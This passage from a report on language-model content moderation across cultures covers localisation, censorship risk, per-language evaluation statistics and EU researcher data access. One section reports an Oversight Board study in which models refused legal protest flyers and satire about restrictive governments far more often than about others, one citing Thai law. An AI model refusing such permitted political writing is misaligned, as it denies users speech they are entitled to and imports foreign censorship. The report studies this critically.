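Telling a model where a post comes from takes almost no effort, but it generally did not help in the CREHate and Multi3Hate experiments. Newer models may make better use of this information, but naming a country can only help a model apply knowledge it already has.

A platform that does not know where a post came from could ask the model to work it out. *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization* (Hossain, Roy and Das, 2025) tested whether three small models from 2023 could identify which of five regions a comment came from. The models named the right region for 39%, 24% and 10% of the comments that each had correctly identified as hateful, compared with about 20% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence about current systems, and the researchers had translated the comments into English,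 which removed the most obvious clue.

Prompting is nevertheless a popular remedy. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan et al., 2026) surveyed over 375 papers on datasets and methods for improving how language software handles culture. More than 70 proposed a new system based on prompting, while 13 proposed one in which people supply cultural expertise. The survey also found that builders of cultural datasets rely more on coarse stand-ins for culture, such as country, than on established social science. Country cannot distinguish a northern Nigerian who writes "aboki" to greet a friend from a southerner who uses it as an insult.

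Some of the surveyed systems put cultural knowledge in the prompt, much as a policy writer can add a line about a new slur. Someone who knows the local culture still has to write that line and notice when it goes out of date.

### Whether localising imports censorship

Local norms can include a government's restrictions on its critics. If a company tells a model to apply the norms of a country where insulting the king is a crime, the model may flag satire that people elsewhere can publish freely. Training data can have the same effect. Fortune (2026) reports that a study in *Nature* found evidence that text from Chinese state-controlled media enters AI training data and can influence models' answers about China. According to Fortune, researchers also found that both GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers closer to Beijing's position when asked in Chinese rather than English. Adding more text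 in a local language may therefore add more of the local government's views.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether what models will write reflects restrictive laws. In March 2026, the researchers asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish some criticism of the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no laws against such criticism or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of requests about the places that punish criticism and 14% of requests about the others.

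The requests were in English and came from an address in Australia, where such criticism is legal. One model still refused to make a flyer about the king of Thailand, citing Thai law against insulting the monarchy. For two other kinds of request, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. The models refused to give an opinion on a government 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused over 90% of requests for violent content about either.

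The cause of the gap is unclear. The Board says it could be training data, companies' later adjustments to the models, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate although it protects free speech, so local law cannot be the whole explanation. Concern for users' safety may also contribute. When the models' answer was that there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of the explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for other governments.

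The experiment shows that a general model can already treat criticism of some governments as more problematic than the same criticism of others. A company that moderates with such a model could import these restrictions without instructing the model to follow local norms. The experiment does not show that localising a moderation model makes it censor more, because the models had not been localised and were writing text instead of judging it.

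### Universal standards and local meanings

The Oversight Board wants companies to apply international human rights standards everywhere. These standards strongly protect political speech, and the Board considers laws that punish criticism of the authorities incompatible with them. Under the United Nations' principles for business, companies should also look for ways to respect human rights when local law conflicts with those rights. A common standard gives a dissident in Thailand the same claim to be heard as one in Chile, and it gives a company grounds to resist a government's demands. If a company must obey a restrictive law, it can block a post only in that country, as some social media companies do.

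One reply is that universal rules still need local interpretation. A moderator enforcing a ban on incitement also needs to know that "madoadoa" (spots) became an ethnic insult in Kenya. Supporters of universal standards can accept this, because a moderator can learn what a word means without adopting the speaker's or the government's view of what people may say. The community data from Uli and AfriHate could help a company apply a universal rule more accurately.

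A harder problem is that a rule can look universal but reflect one country's priorities, as with Meta's rule on dangerous organisations, which drew partly on US terrorist lists. Das and colleagues similarly ask whose ethics guide moderation, and argue that platforms rarely make an active effort to include minorities when they define harm. This objection seems stronger against company rules presented as neutral than against human rights law's protection of political criticism.

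Human rights standards also do not settle every dispute about offence. The Mod-Guide trial included the statement "Hindus should not worship idols". This may be a sincere religious belief, so a standard that protects religious opinion would probably leave the post up. Hindus in Bangladesh may still find it hurtful, particularly after repeated attacks on their community. Feedback is a possible compromise, because it can explain to the writer why the post is offensive while leaving it up.

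Another post in the collection mocked people who were guarding temples and asked readers to call the writer if the idols needed breaking. The same history makes this look less like a rude joke and more like a possible threat. Local knowledge could change the decision in this case, even under a universal rule against incitement.

### Who speaks for the community

Asking "the community" assumes that its members agree and treat each other fairly. Most of the Hindu participants in Mod-Guide came from underprivileged castes, which Das and colleagues saw as a safeguard against upper-caste interpretations of Hinduism. Participants from dominant castes might have given different examples and explanations. Even the statement about idols divides Hindus, since some schools of Hinduism do not permit idols.

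A representative sample would not necessarily be fairer, because most of its members may share a prejudice against a minority, as many people in Myanmar did against the Rohingya. Uli's builders deliberately chose women and LGBTQ people with experience of abuse or of responding to it, rather than a cross-section of Indians, because the tool was for people like them. A company using jury learning could similarly reserve seats for members of the group that a post attacks.

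This helps with missed harm, but the targets of a post are not always the best judges of whether it is harmless. They may be quicker than others to see hostility in an ambiguous joke, and they may misread the dialect of a speaker from another minority. Divided communities may also distrust the same decision for opposite reasons. Das and colleagues describe earlier research on Quora, a question-and-answer site, in which Bengali Hindus accused moderators of favouring Muslims and Bengali Muslims accused them of favouring Hindus.

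## Methods for evaluating moderation across communities

A company that adds local data or changes its prompts still has to check whether moderation has improved for the people it had served badly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because the largest languages dominate it. Evaluators can instead compare error rates across languages and dialects, but chance, one-sided reporting and disputed labels can distort the comparison.

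### A protocol for comparing languages

Sabadin and colleagues propose a protocol that treats the gap between the best- and worst-served language communities as a main result. Native speakers write or validate the test cases for each language or dialect, because translated text differs from how people in a community write. The protocol pairs each harmful case with a harmless one that shares as much of its wording as possible but has a different function. For example, the same request might come from a stranger in one case and a parent in the other. The test set also includes harmful cases without offensive words and, for communities that mix languages or write in another language's script, cases that do the same.

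For each language, the evaluator reports the rates of wrongful flagging and missed harm, each with a confidence interval and the number of cases. The report also compares the system's AUC with the accuracy of native speakers on the same cases. Without that comparison, a system that works equally badly in every language could look fair. For instance, the small Qwen guard model wrongly flagged 40–50% of harmless cases in ten of the eleven languages tested, so its results for those ten were similar but poor.

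Evaluators record who labelled the test cases, how those people are connected to the community and how they settled disagreements. They keep the cases out of training data and replace them regularly, since the vocabulary of abuse changes.

Test cases that reflect local speech are hard to compare across languages. If Kenyans write subtle ethnic insults and Britons write crude ones, a system will do worse in Swahili partly because the Swahili test is harder. Native speakers' accuracy on the same cases helps to interpret the result. If Kenyans find the insults obvious, the system probably lacks knowledge that they have, but if they disagree about them, the cases may be ambiguous.

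Nobody has yet applied the whole protocol. In their own trial, Sabadin and colleagues used public, template-based test suites in which the harmless cases resembled the hateful ones but were not matched to them one by one. They also found no suitable test sets for grooming, coercion or scams in any language.

### Why one error rate misleads

The list of offensive words in that trial shows what can happen when an evaluator reports only wrongful flags.

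| | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Mandarin | 41.5% | 54.3% | 0.52 |
| Polish | 13.6% | 85.0% | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 0.48 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

The list flagged harmless cases most often in English and least often in Arabic and Hindi (first column), but the low rates reflect how little it matched in those two languages, not better treatment of their speakers. It matched few Arabic words of any kind and missed all the implicit hate. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script, so they matched nothing in the romanised test cases.

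Reporting only one type of error can also make a change look like progress when it only exchanges one error for the other. When Sabadin and colleagues restored very common words they had removed from the list, the share of implicit hate missed in English fell from 60.7% to 45.7%, but wrongful flagging rose from 52.7% to 70.2%. Balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.42. They also warn platforms that a lack of flags in a poorly supported language does not mean its speakers are safe.

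### How large a gap chance produces

Even if a system serves them all equally well, its measured error rates will differ across languages, because each rate comes from a limited number of cases. With a true error rate $e$ and $n$ independent cases, the standard deviation of the measured rate is $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$. For a 10% error rate and 100 cases, that is 3 percentage points.

The gap between best and worst compares the luckiest language with the unluckiest. Its expected size under equal service is roughly

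$$d_K\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}},$$

where $d_K$ depends on the number of languages $K$ and is about 3.08 for ten. Ten equally served languages with 100 cases each will therefore show an expected gap of 9.2 points. Quadrupling the cases to 400 per language halves it to 4.6. These are the simulated gaps, in percentage points, that Sabadin and colleagues report for a true error rate of 10% everywhere:

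| Languages compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

A company that extended its test from five languages to twenty, with 100 cases in each, could see the measured gap between languages grow by about four points even if its service had not changed. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in six measures of disparity, some of which Microsoft, IBM and LinkedIn had built into their fairness software. If an evaluator divides the same test set into 15 age groups and, separately, into 40 language groups of equal size, the system will tend to look less fair by language even if the true differences are the same.

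A permutation test can check whether a measured gap in error rates between languages is larger than chance would produce. The evaluator pools the outcomes (error or correct) from all languages and randomly reassigns them, keeping the number for each language the same. After thousands of these shuffles, the average gap estimates the gap expected from chance alone. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the measured one.

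Cases built from the same template have to stay together in the shuffle, because a system tends to get them all right or all wrong. Each language in the trial had about 140 cases of implicit hate but only about 20 templates. This grouping made the expected chance gap about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent cases. Since the chance gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, the 140 cases gave only as much precision as about $140/1.7^2\approx 48$ independent ones.

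In this test, PolyGuard's wrongful flagging varied between languages no more than expected by chance, with a measured gap of 12.3 points and an expected gap of 12.6 (p = 0.50). The gap for missed implicit hate was 39.3 points, far above the 12.7 expected by chance (p < 0.001).

Sabadin and colleagues also recommend reporting how far the measured gap exceeds the chance gap. This excess is a useful warning, but it can understate the true gap. If nine languages have a true error rate of 10% and a tenth has 40%, with 100 cases each, the measured gap will average about 34 points and shuffling will give a chance gap of about 10. The excess is then about 24 points, although the true gap is 30. Subtracting the whole chance gap corrects too much here because the tenth language ranks worst due to its higher true error rate, not chance.

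When scores differ only slightly between languages, the lowest-scoring language probably ranks last partly by chance, so an evaluator should retest it on new cases before calling it the worst served.

### Why the usual bootstrap interval fails

Researchers often use a bootstrap to show how uncertain a result is. They draw a new sample of the same size from each language's existing cases, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap between languages. After many repetitions, they report the range of the middle 95% of results. This range should contain the true gap about 95% of the time. In simulations with ten languages, Sabadin and colleagues found that the range never contained the true gap when that gap was zero, and contained it only 64–76% of the time when it was 10 points.

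One reason is that the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative, so the results pile up above zero instead of falling on both sides of it. The other is that resampling adds a second round of noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues show that if the true rate is $\mu$, the variance of a resampled rate $Y^*$ is almost double that of the original measurement:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y^*)=\frac{2\mu(1-\mu)}{n}-\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n^2}.$$

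With a 10% error rate and 100 cases per language, resampling raises the standard deviation of the measured error rate from 3 percentage points to 4.2. Among ten equally served languages, this increases the average gap between the highest and lowest measured error rates from about 9 points to about 13.

Lum and colleagues suggest measuring the variance of error rates across groups instead of the gap, because they can calculate exactly how much noise inflates the variance. The expected variance of the measured rates equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so the evaluator subtracts an estimate of the average sampling variance. For a bootstrap interval, the evaluator subtracts the nearly doubled variance given above. In simulations with 100 groups that differed in performance, the ordinary interval contained the true value in 10–15% of runs and the corrected interval in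 93–95%. When the groups performed equally, the ordinary interval contained it in 0% of runs and the corrected interval in over 99%.

The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The ordinary interval indicated that the share of high earners the model correctly identified varied by race and by age, but the corrected interval was consistent with no difference. But a variance is harder for the public to interpret than a gap, and it doesn't show who is worst served. Sabadin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to always publish the error rate for the worst-served language, with its interval.

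### How many cases a test needs and what they cost

If the error rate is 10% in most languages, testing about 200 cases per language gives an 80% chance of detecting a language with a 20% error rate. Detecting a language with a 15% error rate takes about 800 cases per language. Each comparison needs its own sample of this size, so 200 harmless cases can't be used to measure how often a system misses harmful content.

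Native speakers would have to write 32,000 cases to detect 5-point shortfalls in both types of error across 20 languages and dialects. Having five people check each case, as in HateCheck, would require another 160,000 judgements. Detecting shortfalls of 10 points or more would take a quarter as many cases and judgements. Templates reduce the amount of writing, but each case then provides less evidence.

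Published test sets such as HateCheck lose value if their cases end up in training data. Keeping a set secret avoids this, but then outsiders cannot check whether its cases are realistic or its labels correct. A compromise is to publish a sample and let independent speakers of each language inspect the rest. When evaluators replace old cases, scores may rise only because the new cases are easier. Running the same system on both the old and new sets would show how much of the change comes from the cases.

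Some communities are too small to measure well. If a system makes 5 errors in 50 cases, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 4% to 21%, compared with about 7% to 15% for 20 errors in 200 cases. Evaluators sometimes leave out small groups because the figures are so uncertain, which Lum and colleagues warn can marginalise those groups further. Merging several dialects into one group narrows the interval but can hide the dialect with the most errors. It seems better to publish the wide interval and have speakers of each dialect examine the individual mistakes, since even a few cases can show that a system misreads a common greeting.

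### Scoring against a spread of human answers

To calculate any of these error rates, evaluators must assume that each case has one correct label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of 117 papers on annotator disagreement, describes a shift towards models that predict the range of annotators' answers or each annotator's answer. Evaluators score these models by how closely their predictions match what the annotators said.

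One comment that Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, discuss criticises men who call their girlfriends degrading names. Three annotators rated it "not offensive" and two "offensive", perhaps because it repeats the insults. Here are predictions from three invented models:

| | Not offensive | Maybe | Offensive | Matches majority | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
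|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 60% | 0% | 40% | | | |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 0% | Yes | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Model C | 45% | 5% | 50% | No | 0.30 | 0.25 |

*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines the Manhattan distance as the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting how far each share has to move along the scale. B scores better than A on the Wasserstein distance because "maybe" is closer to "offensive" than "not offensive" is. Model C is closest to the annotators by both measures, but a test against the majority label would mark only C wrong.

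*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition for models that learn from disagreement. The competition uses these distances instead of cross-entropy, which earlier editions used. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that cross-entropy can penalise errors unfairly and hide meaningful differences between models.

Evaluators may also want to distinguish mild uncertainty from a real split. Zhang and Çöltekin propose an Opposition Index,

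$$2\min(P_{\text{low}},P_{\text{high}})(1-P_{\text{mid}}),$$

where the three terms are the shares of low, high and middle ratings. It is 0.8 for the comment about girlfriends, but only 0.16 if one person says "not offensive", three say "maybe" and one says "offensive". A company could use the index to decide which posts need more annotators. Models often underestimate it for the most divisive posts, so it is safer to calculate it from people's ratings than from a model's predictions.

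None of these scores shows who disagrees. If ten people split evenly over a post, the index is 1 whether Egyptians and Americans are each divided or all the Egyptians are on one side and all the Americans on the other. An evaluator has to compare the model with each community separately to detect whether it serves some communities worse than others. That requires personal information about annotators and risks treating a community as if its members all thought alike. Small panels are also unreliable.

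Some of the disagreement among annotators is also noise. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Asking some annotators the same question twice would help separate carelessness from a stable difference of opinion. Xu and Jurgens add that most fairness evaluations in this field report differences between groups without stating what result would be fair. Even with a model that perfectly predicts the 60–40 split on the comment about girlfriends, a platform still has to decide whether to remove the comment.

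### What outside auditors need from platforms

To measure wrongful removals on a platform, auditors need a random sample of removed posts that speakers of the relevant dialect can judge. Measuring missed harm requires a random sample of posts that stayed up. Auditors also need the total number of posts in each language, the rules in force at the time, and a record of whether software or a person made each decision.

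Public data supplies only part of this, because it leaves out posts the platform has already removed. It has also become harder to get. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter ended free access to its research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024. The study of a full day of tweets would be much harder to repeat now.

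The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two legal routes to data from platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT joined this group in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe both routes. Under Article 40(12), independent researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get publicly accessible data. Under Article 40(4), researchers affiliated with a research organisation can apply for non-public data through a national regulator. They must disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

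The second route could supply most of what an audit needs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data researchers may request, including information about moderation systems, logs of changes to them, archives of moderated content and records of what individual users saw. Platforms cannot automatically refuse requests on commercial grounds, though a regulator may require researchers to work inside a secure system.

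In practice, the route has been slow. One team applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened in October 2025. According to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), the Irish regulator rejected the request about 80 working days later because it failed five of seven criteria, including proof of independence and data security. In September 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported from a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller that regulators had not yet approved any application for non-public data. Weller also found that the platforms' data catalogues were superficial. This makes applying harder because researchers have to specify the data they want and justify their need for it, a problem that Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls the "data standoff".

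Regulators have done more to enforce access to public data. In October 2025, the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had breached their duty to provide this access. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports a final decision against X, under which platforms may not use prices to restrict research, exclude researchers because of their location or affiliation, or use contracts to ban automated data collection.

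The law also requires the largest platforms to assess their own risks and undergo independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, present a searchable library of the resulting documents, which they describe as lengthy and often hard to understand. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to require that these risk assessments include error rates for every language community a service reaches. This would be especially useful for Arabic and Turkish, which many people in the EU speak but are not official EU languages.

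The law grants access only for research on risks within the EU. A researcher could probably justify a request about Arabic posts seen in France or Germany, but would find it harder to justify one about Quechua posts in Peru or Amharic posts that few people outside Ethiopia read.
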